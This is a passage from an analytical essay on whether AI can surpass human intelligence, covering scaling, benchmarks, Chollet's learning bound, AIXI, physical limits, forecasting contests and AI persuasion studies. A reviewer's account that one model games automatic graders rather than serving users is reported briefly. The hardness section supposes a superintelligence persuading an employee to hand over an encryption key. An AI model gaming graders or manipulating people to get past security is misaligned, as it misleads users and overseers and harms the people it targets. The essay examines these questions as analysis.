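Methods would then account for more than half of the growth. With Ord's older factor of three, their share is 44%. Estimates like these count any gain that compute doesn't explain as better software, even if it came from better training data. The contributions of methods and compute are also hard to separate in principle, because researchers need compute to run the experiments that lead to new methods.

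Reinforcement learning has also contributed. After a model has learned to predict text, the developer gives it problems with checkable answers and lets it try each one many times. The computer adjusts the parameters to make the successful attempts more likely. This teaches the model to pursue a result instead of continuing a text plausibly, and it can greatly improve the model's mathematics without improving its predictions of ordinary writing.

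According to Epoch AI, the best score on its index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. The change came roughly when developers turned to reinforcement learning and to "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and the timing suggests that these methods have been important. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, while models without such reasoning have improved by 6 points a year. This comparison is only suggestive, because developers have put most of their effort into reasoning models, and the others might have done better with the same attention.

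Letting a finished model run for longer before it answers also helps, without any change to the model. Jones measured this in Hex by letting his networks search more moves ahead before each turn. Ten times more compute in training could replace about 15 times more during play, so a developer can choose where to use it. The amount used to answer a single question can be very large. Ord told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that a preview version of OpenAI's o3 wrote as much text as the whole *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to solve a puzzle that his ten-year-old could solve in a couple of minutes. Astra's two results on ARC-AGI-3 show that the surrounding software can also matter a great deal, since the same model scored 37 points higher with a different harness.

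If cognitive resources are defined broadly to include data and methods, all of these count, and the record supports premise 2. It gives much less support to the narrower claim that simply enlarging today's systems would have produced the same results, or would produce the next ones. The difference matters for prediction because a company with enough money can buy ten times as many chips, but it can't be sure of finding another improvement as good as reinforcement learning.

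### What the scores leave open

The Epoch index rises in nearly a straight line, but this doesn't show that ability does too. The formula guarantees only that equal steps on the index multiply the odds of success on a given test by equal amounts. A step that multiplies the odds by ten takes a model from 1% to 9%, from 50% to 91%, or from 99% to 99.9%. The first gain might make little practical difference, and the second might put people out of work. The third matters a great deal for landing aircraft and very little for suggesting recipes. Elo has the same limitation. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether exponentially growing compute brings linear growth in ability, exponential growth or something in between, and we can't determine this from any index without an agreed unit of ability.

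Scores can also rise without most users noticing. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz finds Fable 5.2 no better than the smaller Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes, but well worth using for very long or difficult tasks. This is to be expected if people mostly ask easy questions, so it isn't evidence that progress has stopped. His complaint about GPT-6.2 Astra, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, is more troubling. He writes that it solves extremely hard problems but often fails to work out what the user wanted, and that it is very good at producing answers that automatic graders score highly. This is one reviewer's impression of one model, but it fits the way reinforcement learning works, since training can improve only what the grader can detect.

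Most tests also measure ability only up to the limit of human knowledge. Somebody had to know the answers to the FrontierMath problems to mark them, and people can solve every puzzle in ARC-AGI-3. A score of 100% on both would show that a model had matched the people who set them, but not whether it had far surpassed them. Chess and Hex don't have this limit, because a game between two programs still has a winner when no human can follow it.

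The remaining question is whether progress that began with human data can continue past the human level. Training a model to imitate people doesn't necessarily limit it to their ability, because predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Cole needed three years of Sundays to find the factors of $2^{67}-1$, but a model predicting his text must find them as soon as it has read the number. A perfect predictor of human writing would therefore have to be superhuman in many respects. Real models are far from perfect, however, and as the detective novel example shows, such rare, difficult tokens barely affect the average loss, so training does little to make models predict them correctly.

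The supply of human text is limited as well. One of Hoffmann and colleagues' methods implies that a model with ten trillion parameters should train on 292 trillion tokens, about 200 times as many as Chinchilla was trained on, and another implies nearly five times more. Genewein and colleagues suggest that models could learn from data they generate themselves by acting in simulations and in the real world. AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way, and recent proofs suggest that the approach can work in mathematics, where a computer can check every step.

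Outside such fields, a system would have to learn from experience, and it would need this ability most once it had learned what people already know. Epoch AI tested the ability in July 2026 with EBR-bench, which has models play a complex board game repeatedly to see whether they improve. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) concludes that they struggle to learn from their attempts. The test came out before GPT-6 Astra, and scores on ARC-AGI-3 more than doubled between July and September, so the weakness may not last.

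## Whether intelligence has a ceiling near the human level

There may be a limit to how efficiently any mind can learn from experience. If people are already close to it, that is a reason to expect intelligence to level off near the human level, which casts doubt on premise 3 of the default argument.

The best-known case for such a limit comes from François Chollet. His *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills. He separates it from skill because developers can produce skill by building knowledge into a system or giving it unlimited training data. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must be good at learning and could have learned many other things, while a chess program may be good at nothing else.

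Leaving out some weights, his measure is an average over many tasks of

$$\frac{\text{difficulty of generalising}}{\text{prior knowledge} + \text{experience}}.$$

The numerator is higher when the task requires a system to handle situations unlike those it learned from. The denominator counts what the system knew at the start and what it took in while learning. If two players with the same background reach the same standard at a new card game, one after 20 games and the other after 20,000, the first is far more intelligent by this measure.

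In posts from March 2026, Chollet also claimed that intelligence has a limit, calling it "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound." He compared improving it to making a ball rounder, where further rounding makes very little difference once the ball is nearly a perfect sphere. The economist Noah Smith quotes the posts in his Noahpinion essay *What will more intelligence actually do for us?*

He is right that a bound exists. Suppose someone picks a whole number between one and a million, and you have to find it by asking yes-or-no questions. Each answer can at best halve the remaining possibilities, and $2^{20}$ is just over a million, so no strategy can guarantee success in fewer than 20 questions. Anyone who halves the range each time does as well as a superintelligence could. Learning from experience has limits of the same kind, because each observation contains limited information.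 But it doesn't follow that people are close to those limits on the problems that matter.

### How close people are to the bound

In the posts that Noahpinion quotes, Chollet does not quantify how far people are from the bound, and he concedes that even smart individuals have not quite reached it. The usual evidence comes from ARC, a set of visual puzzles he designed to measure how well a system generalises from a few examples. Towell, in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, disagrees with Chollet but accepts this part of his case. He points out that people score about 85% on ARC, while AI systems scored much lower despite having far more data.

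That comparison is out of date. In July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation verified that Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on the original version of the test. Chollet could fairly reply that developers achieved this score through training data. But even when people were far ahead, their lead showed only that they learned better than the machines of the time, not that they were close to the best possible.

ARC also suits people by design. Chollet built it around knowledge as close as possible to what humans are born with, so that he could compare humans and machines fairly. A test like that can't show how efficiently we learn things that evolution did not prepare us for. *Notes on 'On the Measure of Intelligence'* (2022) gives an example of this unevenness in human ability. People are good at finding the shortest route through a set of points but bad at finding the longest. The two problems look similar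 mathematically, but our ancestors had far more reason to look for short routes than long ones.

Chollet himself once stressed that intelligence depends on the situation. *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* reproduces his summary of his 2017 essay, in which he wrote that there is no such thing as general intelligence. If so, intelligence can reach a ceiling only for some range of problems. Towell argues that human intelligence has reached one for the problems our ancestors faced, which involved a moderate number of things that they could consider a few at a time.

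His main example of a different kind of problem is protein folding. A protein's shape depends on how hundreds or thousands of its parts affect one another, far more than anyone can hold in mind. Biologists worked for decades on predicting these shapes, with help from computers, before AlphaFold did it well. Chollet could answer that people built AlphaFold, so it is one more tool that extends human intelligence. That is true, but people needed the tool because they could not find these patterns with their own working memory, however efficiently they learned.

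Towell also thinks hunches show that we are missing something. An experienced mechanic may know that an engine is about to fail without being able to explain why. If the brain detects patterns that are too complicated for conscious reasoning, a mind that could reason about them directly would learn more from the same experience. This is speculative, but one would expect this kind of inefficiency in a mind some way below the bound.

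Smith suspects that people are near the maximum in a few areas, such as drawing conclusions from very little data. He observes that the mathematician Terence Tao seems superhuman when talking about mathematics but sounds like any fairly smart person when recommending a restaurant. This may only mean that intelligence helps very little in choosing restaurants.

### Efficiency and ability

Even if people turn experience into skill almost perfectly, their ability still depends on how much experience they have. The best gas-fired power stations turn a little over 60% of the energy in their fuel into electricity, so no future design could double that share. But a power station still produces vastly more electricity than a portable generator, because it burns more fuel. Similarly, an AI that learned no more efficiently than people do could surpass them by learning from far more experience.

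Patel raised a version of this point with Chollet on the Dwarkesh Podcast, asking why a system would need to handle unfamiliar situations if it had already seen everything. Chollet answered that this would be memorisation, whereas intelligence means adapting to things one is not prepared for. He is right by his definition, but anyone competing with the system would care more about what it could do. His answer matters most in fields where new situations keep arising, because past experience cannot cover them all.

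Chollet accepts that machines will have greater speed, unlimited working memory and perfect recall. He considers these separate from intelligence and says people can mostly get them from external tools. But such tools, like writing in Deutsch's example, add storage rather than working memory.

Speed and memory can also improve the conversion ratio itself. In a simple substitution cipher, every letter of a message stands for some other letter. There are about $4 \times 10^{26}$ possible keys, so finding the right one takes about 88 bits of information. The mathematician Claude Shannon showed how to calculate the amount of text this requires. Because English is so predictable, each letter of the coded message supplies roughly 3.2 bits towards finding the key:

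$$88 \div 3.2 \approx 28\ \text{letters}.$$

With far fewer letters than that, several different messages would make sense and no mind could know which was right. Most people find a 28-letter message extremely hard to solve and would much rather have a hundred letters. A computer that tries millions of keys can often solve a message with less text than a person needs, because it tests more hypotheses against the same evidence. On this puzzle people come within a factor of about four of the bound, which favours Chollet. But more computing power helps to close the remaining gap, so he can't treat speed and learning efficiency as unrelated.

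### The best possible agent

AIXI, the agent with the highest possible score on the Legg-Hutter measure, is the most general statement of what a perfect learner would do. It starts with every hypothesis about the world that a computer program can express. After seeing some data $x$, it gives each hypothesis $\mu$ a weight proportional to

$$2^{-K(\mu)} \times P(x \mid \mu),$$

where $K(\mu)$ is again the length of the shortest program, and $P(x \mid \mu)$ is the probability that the hypothesis gave to what AIXI saw.

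Suppose a coin lands heads ten times in a row, and that "this coin is fair" takes 3 bits to write while "this coin always lands heads" takes 5. Before the first toss, the fair-coin hypothesis has four times the weight of the other. The probability of ten heads is only 1 in 1,024 if the coin is fair, but 1 if it always lands heads, so after ten tosses "always heads" has 256 times the weight. AIXI weights all its hypotheses this way, uses the weighted mixture to predict what would follow from each possible plan, and chooses the plan with the highest expected reward.

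Genewein and colleagues point out that AIXI needs no separate instruction to be curious. An experiment that would help it choose between hypotheses can bring more reward later, so AIXI includes that benefit when it compares plans. It stops experimenting when further knowledge would no longer increase its reward.

A simplified case shows why learning of this kind is so efficient. Suppose that every hypothesis makes definite yes-or-no predictions, and the learner always goes with the majority of the weight. Each time the learner is wrong, it can discard hypotheses that hold at least half of the remaining weight. The true hypothesis starts with a weight of $2^{-K}$ and is never discarded, so the learner can make at most $K$ mistakes. If the rules of a world take 1,000 bits to write down, the learner will make at most 1,000 mistakes in predicting it, however long it lasts.

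No computer can do this in full. To find out whether a program predicts the data, you have to run it until it makes a prediction, and some programs never do. For example, a program might search for an even number greater than two that is not the sum of two primes, and make its prediction only when it finds one. Mathematicians don't know whether such a number exists. Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Ignoring slow programs avoids this difficulty, but there are still too many programs to run. A 300-bit program is about as long as a 38-character sentence, and there are about $2 \times 10^{90}$ such programs, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

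AIXI therefore sets a maximum, but it doesn't show how far below it people are, since nobody can calculate a person's score. AIXI also makes the best use of data by applying unlimited computation to it, while every real mind has limited amounts of both. A person could be far below AIXI and still be close to the best that any mind could do on a brain's 20 watts. A machine with more power might do much better, though it would still be far below AIXI.

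The theory also has a gap when applied to physical agents. Genewein and colleagues note that AIXI considers only computable worlds and is not computable itself, so it cannot model itself as part of the world. A real agent has to, since other things can damage it or switch it off. Recent work extends the theory to agents that are part of the world they reason about.

A particular design can have a ceiling even if intelligence in general has none near the human level. Every practical learner relies on built-in assumptions, which save it from searching through every possibility. Genewein and colleagues explain that such assumptions usually limit the best performance a system can reach, and that extra compute can't remove the limit. They add that current models stop improving fairly soon as developers give them more time to think. The human brain may have reached a ceiling of this kind, in which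 case minds built differently might still surpass it.

### Physical limits on computing

Genewein and colleagues list four physical limits that would apply to any superintelligence. The speed of light limits how fast signals can travel. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. Bremermann's limit caps how fast a given mass can process information, and the Bekenstein bound caps how much information can fit in a given space with a given amount of energy.

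Rough figures show how far a brain is from each of them.

| Limit | Maximum | Human brain |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of light | 300 million metres a second | About 75 metres a second |
| Landauer's principle, for 20 watts at body temperature | $7 \times 10^{21}$ bits erased a second | $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ signals between neurons a second |
| Bremermann's limit, for 1.4 kilograms | $2 \times 10^{50}$ bits a second | $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ signals a second |
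| Bekenstein bound, for a brain's size and mass | About $10^{42}$ bits stored | Perhaps $10^{15}$ bits |

The signal counts assume that a brain has $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ connections between neurons and that each passes on about one signal a second. No one knows how to build a computer that approaches the last two maximums, so they aren't useful to engineers.

Landauer's limit is more informative. At body temperature $T$, erasing a bit takes at least

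$$kT \ln 2 \approx 3 \times 10^{-21}\ \text{joules},$$

where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. If each signal in the brain counts as one bit operation, the brain uses between 7 million and 70 million times the minimum energy. But a signal may do the work of many bit operations. If it does the work of a thousand, the brain uses only 7,000 to 70,000 times the minimum.

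A recent AI chip does very roughly $2 \times 10^{15}$ calculations a second on a kilowatt, or $5 \times 10^{-13}$ joules per calculation. That is about 170 million times Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit, or 170,000 times the minimum if each calculation erases a thousand bits. Both estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Landauer's principle applies only to erasing information, so a computer that erased nothing could in theory use less energy than this minimum, although nobody has built a practical one.

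So computing power has no physical ceiling near the human level, but that does not establish how much intelligence the extra computing would bring. By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, a language model's avoidable prediction error halves with every 90-fold increase in compute. Using 170,000 times as much would cut that error about sixfold, and 170 million times as much would cut it about 18-fold. Nobody knows whether a sixfold cut would produce anything like the gap between chimpanzees and people. Developers can also build more chips and find better methods, so these figures do not show how far AI can go.

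### Where natural selection stopped

Another argument for a ceiling comes from evolution. In *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets*, Miles bases it on the work of the biologist John Maynard Smith, who counted language as one of only eight major transitions in the history of life.

Miles argues that intelligence normally stays low because clever animals are good at cheating one another, which keeps their groups small. Baboons live in groups of up to a couple of hundred, and chimpanzees rarely in groups of more than a hundred. People escaped this limit when language and shared ideas allowed thousands of strangers to cooperate. But from then on, culture rather than genes held groups together, so natural selection stopped favoring greater intelligence. Miles concludes that humans are the smartest beings the universe can produce "naturally", and that any aliens will be about as bright as we are,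 however advanced their technology.

Culture probably did not end natural selection. Selection continues wherever inherited differences affect how many children survive. Many adults can digest milk, for example, because of genetic variants that spread after people began keeping dairy animals. Muthukrishna and Henrich even think culture favoured larger brains, because there was more worth learning.

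Even if Miles is right about selection, intelligence beyond what selection rewards could still exist. Wild cattle produce about as much milk as their calves need, because natural selection did not favor more. Farmers bred cattle for higher yields, and a modern dairy cow gives several times as much as her calf could drink. Miles claims that intellects much higher than ours cannot exist anywhere in the universe, but his argument covers only minds that evolved without help. His technologically advanced aliens could breed or build smarter ones.

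If he is right about selection, social life is another possible reason why evolution stopped at our level, along with narrow hips and scarce food. None of these reasons implies a ceiling on intelligence.

### Concepts that nobody has taught

Current AI systems learn mostly from what people have written, and they may be unable to go beyond the concepts in that writing. Genewein and colleagues call this the abstraction barrier. One of them, Alexander Lerchner, argues that computation alone cannot discover basic new concepts, because discovering them requires an agent that has experiences and can connect symbols to physical reality.

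They imagine a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but text that contains only the science known before Newton. They think it very unlikely that the model would arrive at general relativity, since it would have no calculus, no theory of gravity and no concept of electromagnetism. That seems right, but no person living before Newton could have done it either. The theory took centuries of work by many people, who could build telescopes and run experiments. The example shows that any mind needs observations and time to develop new concepts.

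Hassabis, quoted by Genewein and colleagues, has suggested a fairer test, which is to give an AI the information that Einstein had in the early 1900s and see whether it comes up with general relativity. In 2025 he said the answer was clearly no. The test would be hard to run properly, because there is much less text from before 1905 than modern training requires, and any later text included by mistake could reveal the theory.

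They describe what is missing using the philosopher Margaret Boden's three kinds of creativity: combining familiar ideas, exploring the possibilities within an existing way of thinking, and creating a new way of thinking. They put most AI achievements in the first two groups. AlphaGo's Move 37 against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 surprised expert commentators and turned out to be very strong. Lee called it creative and beautiful, but people had supplied the board, the rules and the definition of winning.

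Mathematics provides a newer example. Noahpinion reports that an AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old claim about when certain systems of formulas can be run backwards, and that Tao used AI to help him understand the solution. So training on human writing does not prevent a model from finding a result that generations of experts had missed. But people had already stated the conjecture in their own concepts, and a single counterexample was enough to refute it, so this too may be exploration within an existing way of thinking.

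Lerchner's requirement of an experiencing agent is the least convincing part of the hypothesis. A robot with cameras and arms could group its observations in a new way, use the groups to make predictions, and keep those that predicted well. It isn't clear what experience would add to this process. Experiments would have to show whether current training methods can do this on a large scale, and Genewein and colleagues leave the question open. They suggest that systems may need to learn much more from raw sensory data and from acting in the world.

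If the barrier is real, it matters more for qualitative superiority than for superintelligence as Genewein and colleagues define it, because many fast copies could together meet their definition even if none exceeded the human level.

New concepts also have to prove useful in the real world, which takes time. An AI might produce a thousand theories of ageing in an afternoon, then have to wait two or three years for mice to grow old before it could test them. Genewein and colleagues warn that intelligence might then grow only as fast as experiments allow. That would slow progress beyond the human level without making that level a ceiling.

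## How far particular tasks reward more intelligence

Headroom on a task is the gap between the best human performance and the best possible performance. Intelligence beyond ours gives no advantage on a task with zero headroom, such as noughts and crosses. A player who makes no mistakes always gets at least a draw, and most people learn how as children, so even a far more intelligent machine will never beat a careful ten-year-old at the game.

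Grace points out that headroom varies from task to task. She sees little where people are already near a known maximum, as in reliably solving a Rubik's cube, or where they already get most of the value. Most of a fork's value, for example, comes from having prongs on a handle, so even a brilliant designer couldn't make one twice as good. She expects more headroom where people use clumsy methods. When she thinks about macroeconomics, for example, she seems to be using her intuitions about water. She guesses that there is a lot of headroom overall, but considers the question open.

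Contests are harder to classify because the benefit of more intelligence depends on how much the other side has. A better lawyer wins more cases, however good lawyers already are, but if both sides hire equally capable machines, the verdicts may be much the same as before. So even where machines can become only slightly better than people, that lead could decide a conflict between them, though it might change almost nothing if everybody had the machines.

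### Chess and Go

If one chess player's Elo rating is $d$ points higher than another's, the stronger player should take a share

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

of the points, where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. Every 400 points of difference multiplies the odds by ten.

Vinding uses these ratings to question the idea that all humans sit close together on a scale that stretches far above them. A beginner is rated about 300, and the highest human rating ever is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. Vinding cites estimates that perfect play would be rated about 3600. On these figures, a beginner is about 2,600 points below Carlsen, who is only about 700 below perfect play. Computers took more than four decades to go from beating novices to beating Kasparov, while their computing power grew a millionfold.

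The estimate of 3600 for perfect play looks too low. The records that Thompson and colleagues collected included a program rated 3547, and Stockfish has since passed 3600 on lists that rank chess programs by their games against each other. These ratings are only loosely tied to human ones, because the programs almost never play people. But Stockfish kept improving after it reached 3600, so it wasn't yet playing perfectly at that rating.

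Draws also compress Elo ratings at the top of the scale. Most experts believe that a perfectly played game of chess is a draw. If a perfect player wins two games in a hundred against a very good program and draws the rest, it scores 51% of the points, which puts it only 7 Elo points ahead. A program that can draw half its games against any opponent will always score at least 25%, so no opponent can be more than 191 Elo points ahead of it. Rating gaps near the top are therefore a poor measure of how much better one player understands the game.

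A gap of seven hundred points is still enormous for the weaker player. By the Elo formula, Carlsen would take about 1.6% of the points against a perfect player, or roughly three draws and no wins in a hundred games. Vinding is right that the human range in chess is wide, but even someone at the top of that range would have almost no chance of winning a single game against the machine.

Go is a better test because the player who moves second receives a bonus that includes half a point, which normally rules out draws. DeepMind rated AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 after 40 days of training, and the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol four games to one at 3,739. That lead of 1,446 points implies odds of about 4,000 to 1. After only three days of training, AlphaGo Zero had already beaten the older version 100 games to none. Ratings from games between programs can exaggerate the lead over people.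 Even so, people had studied Go for more than two thousand years and were still playing far below what was possible, which they could not have discovered by comparing themselves with one another.

### Chaos

Three kinds of limit would hold back any mind, however well it reasoned: chaos, computational hardness and missing data.

In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every $T$ days, starts at $\varepsilon$ and makes the forecast useless once it reaches $\Delta$, the forecast lasts for

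$$T \log_2 \frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon}\ \text{days}.$$

Suppose errors in a weather forecast double every two days and start at a sixteenth of the size that would make the forecast useless. The forecast then lasts four doublings, or eight days. Instruments a thousand times more precise would allow about ten more doublings, adding 20 days, and instruments a million times more precise would add 40. Greater precision helps less with real weather, because errors the size of a single cloud double within hours. Meteorologists usually put the limit for day-to-day forecasts at about two weeks. Grace, writing for AI Impacts, therefore doubts that AI could predict the weather much further ahead than people can.

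A smarter mind could build better instruments and learn more from the same readings, but each time it extends its forecast by the same amount, it has to multiply the precision of its measurements again. This is a serious objection to stories in which a superintelligence foresees a long chain of events and sets it off with one well-chosen action.

Chaos limits a mind less if the mind can keep acting. You can't predict where a broom balanced on your palm will be leaning in a minute, because small tilts grow quickly, but you can keep it upright by watching it and moving your hand. You only need to predict the next fraction of a second, and someone with faster reactions could balance a much shorter stick. A fast mind could likewise manage a company or a battle that it could not forecast, provided it saw what was happening and could respond. Chaos also leaves many averages predictable. Nobody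 knows whether it will rain in Oslo on a given day next July, but July will be warmer than January.

### Computational hardness

Some problems take an impractical amount of calculation to solve exactly. A driver who has to visit 60 towns and return home can choose from about $7 \times 10^{79}$ routes, nearly as many as there are atoms in the observable universe. Nobody knows a method guaranteed to find the shortest route quickly on every map. Most computer scientists think none exists, though nobody has proved it.

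The essayist Gwern Branwen replies that approximate answers often suffice. A delivery company loses very little if its route is 1% longer than the best one, and ordinary programs find routes that good in seconds. The theory also concerns the worst possible map, and real maps are usually much easier. Programs have found the exact shortest route through thousands of towns. People also face the same limits, and nobody has given a reason to think the problems become intractable just above the human level.

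His reply fails where a nearly right answer is worthless. A common kind of encryption uses a 128-bit key, which has about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ possible values. Trying them all at a trillion guesses a second would take about ten billion billion years, and a key with one wrong bit reveals nothing. Unless cryptographers have missed a shortcut, a superintelligence could not break the encryption itself. But a hard problem protects people only if there is no easier way around it, and a superintelligence might persuade an employee to hand over the key or find a mistake in the software that stores it, as human thieves do.

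### Missing data

The economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski discuss a different kind of limit in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*. Some questions stay open however much data of the same kind one collects, because the relevant data are missing. Their example is a survey that some people do not answer. Let $r$ be the share who answer and $m$ the share of those people who say yes. If we assume nothing about the others, the share of the whole population who would say yes can be anywhere from

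$$mr \quad \text{to} \quad mr + (1 - r).$$

Recent American election polls commonly get answers from fewer than 2% of the people they contact. Suppose exactly 2% answer, and 52% of them favour a candidate. Her true support could then be anywhere from about 1% to about 99%. Polling ten times as many people at the same response rate would not change this range.

Only assumptions or a different kind of data can narrow the uncertainty caused by missing data. Pollsters usually assume that people who don't answer resemble similar people who do. Stronger assumptions give more precise results but less reason to believe them. The problem is deeper in medicine, because nobody can observe how a patient who received treatment A would have fared under treatment B. Dominitz and Manski see no sign that present AI methods will handle such problems better than people do, and they worry that the usual machine-learning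 approach to missing data may do more harm than good.

Dominitz and Manski are right that no amount of reasoning can supply the missing answers. But pollsters do far better than a range from 1% to 99%, because they know how similar people voted in the past. Choosing good assumptions is a skill, and Dominitz and Manski count judging which possibilities are realistic as part of intelligence. They don't show that people are the best possible judges. A smarter mind might also notice that tax records or phone data would answer the question, and get them. Missing data still limits a mind that can investigate, but less firmly than one that has to work with a fixed set of records.

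### Forecasting political events

Narayanan and Kapoor have made the most useful prediction about how far AI can outperform people, because events can prove it wrong. They accept that machines far outperform people at chess, but attribute this to speed, which they think is irrelevant to most work. In many other areas, they argue, outcomes are partly random and people already do nearly as well as possible. One of their two examples is "forecasting geopolitical events (say elections)", where they predict that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans", particularly teams, and especially teams with simple automated tools.

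The usual measure of a forecast shows what they have in mind. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability that somebody gave and what happened, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. If an event really has probability $q$ and the forecaster says $p$, the expected score is

$$q(1-q) + (p-q)^2.$$

No forecaster can remove the part of a Brier score that comes from chance. For an event with a 70% probability, a perfect forecaster says 70% and expects a score of 0.21, while one who says 60% expects 0.22 (lower is better). If chance accounts for most of a competent person's score, even a superintelligence will score only slightly better.

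However, the probability depends on what the forecaster knows. An election that looks like a coin toss from abroad may be nearly certain to someone who has read the early returns. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, describes how Preseen's system read Amharic documents from Ethiopia's election board for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. A forecaster who reads more can therefore reduce even the "irreducible" part of the error.

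AI forecasters improved quickly in 2026. ForecastBench is a continuing test that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were no longer statistically distinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, but the institute says the results fit parity better than superiority.

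Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes that AI has even matched superforecasters. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objections are specific. The superforecasters' results date from July 2024. They worked mostly alone, though research shows that teams do better, and they rarely updated their forecasts. An AI can also score well by copying market prices. In an earlier test that gave GPT-4.5 the market price for each question, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

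The complaint about copying has some independent support. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked whether any of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had beaten the market prices they were given. None clearly had, after allowing for the number of forecasters tested, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. We would see this result if the market were already near the limit of forecasting accuracy, but also if all the forecasters relied on the market and too few questions had been settled to reveal a small advantage.

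Live competitions avoid the problem of an old human baseline. The forecasting site Metaculus had ten professional forecasters answer 99 questions about events in the first five months of 2026, as a benchmark for the best bots. Good Judgment points out that, by Metaculus's own account, the site's professionals have led every quarterly competition by a large margin. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the lead was 20 points on the site's scale in the second quarter of 2025. But on 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that there were hundreds of entrants, and that one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million on a prediction market in seven months. Those winnings are weaker evidence of skill than they sound,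 because among many thousands of gamblers somebody will have an extraordinary run.

The prediction names elections, so the US Senate elections in November would have been an ideal test of it, but no AI took part in the comparison available. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compared superforecasters with the betting market Polymarket on 16 races. The superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.086, against 0.101 for Polymarket (lower is better). These scores assume that the Democrat won in Alaska, where the race was undecided. Sixteen races are too few to prove much, but if people can beat the market, its accuracy is not the upper limit for forecasting.

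Planning also requires forecasting what would happen *if* somebody took a certain action, which these contests mostly leave out. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions about a year earlier, and that specialists thought the systems were still behind the best superforecasters.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting has held so far, since nobody has shown an AI meaningfully outperforming a trained team on political events. Their explanation is less convincing, because skilled people differ so much in how well they forecast. The psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. Given a gap that large, it would be a coincidence if the best human forecasters were already as good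 as it is possible to be. If AI systems stay level with superforecasters for several years while improving at everything else, that would be good evidence of a ceiling.

### Persuasion

The second half of the prediction is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". Narayanan and Kapoor stress the self-interest condition. They criticise earlier experiments in which people gave up nothing by changing their minds, or only had to give a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do voluntarily.

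*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports the largest comparison of AI and human persuaders so far, with 18,978 text conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a political claim from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or an AI that argued for it, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had three weeks' notice and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinions 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

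The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The tool let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They used more facts afterwards but did not become significantly more persuasive, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

The debaters wrote 54 words per message on average and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words and replied in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it lost its lead and did exactly as well as the coached debaters. Its checkable claims also fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of *accurate* claims did.

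This is a difference of speed by the test of speeding up the lesser mind, since a debater who could write 300 well-informed words in a second would probably have done as well as the AI. Real debaters can't write that fast, and the person they are talking to won't wait an hour for each reply. Narayanan and Kapoor thought speed mattered in few areas outside games, and persuasion seems to be one of those few areas.

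In a last experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a professional from a fundraising firm. Compared with a neutral chat, the professionals raised 6.6 pence more per person and the AI raised 21.3 pence more. This experiment has the same weakness as the £20 test, with even less at stake. Giving away a few pence to help children doesn't go against a person's interests in any sense that matters for safety, and it is weak evidence about whether an AI could talk a guard into opening a door.

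Most of the effect also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in the opinion experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's effect among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. In the donation experiment, neither effect was detectable after about four and a half months.

The experiments therefore don't refute the prediction as Narayanan and Kapoor worded it, but they are strong evidence against the reason behind it, that people already persuade about as well as anyone could. After allowing for chance, the researchers found that none of the 275 people whose results they estimated separately did better than the AI. There may still be a limit on how well anyone can persuade people to harm themselves, since people have good reasons to resist that, but nobody can run the experiment that would settle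 whether there is.

### Mathematics

Mathematics has more room for performance above the human level than almost any other subject. There is no end to the theorems one could prove, and mathematicians don't have to wait for slow experiments. Chaos and missing data hardly limit progress, but computational hardness does, because some short statements have only enormously long proofs. If intelligence well above the human level becomes evident early in any subject, it should do so in mathematics.

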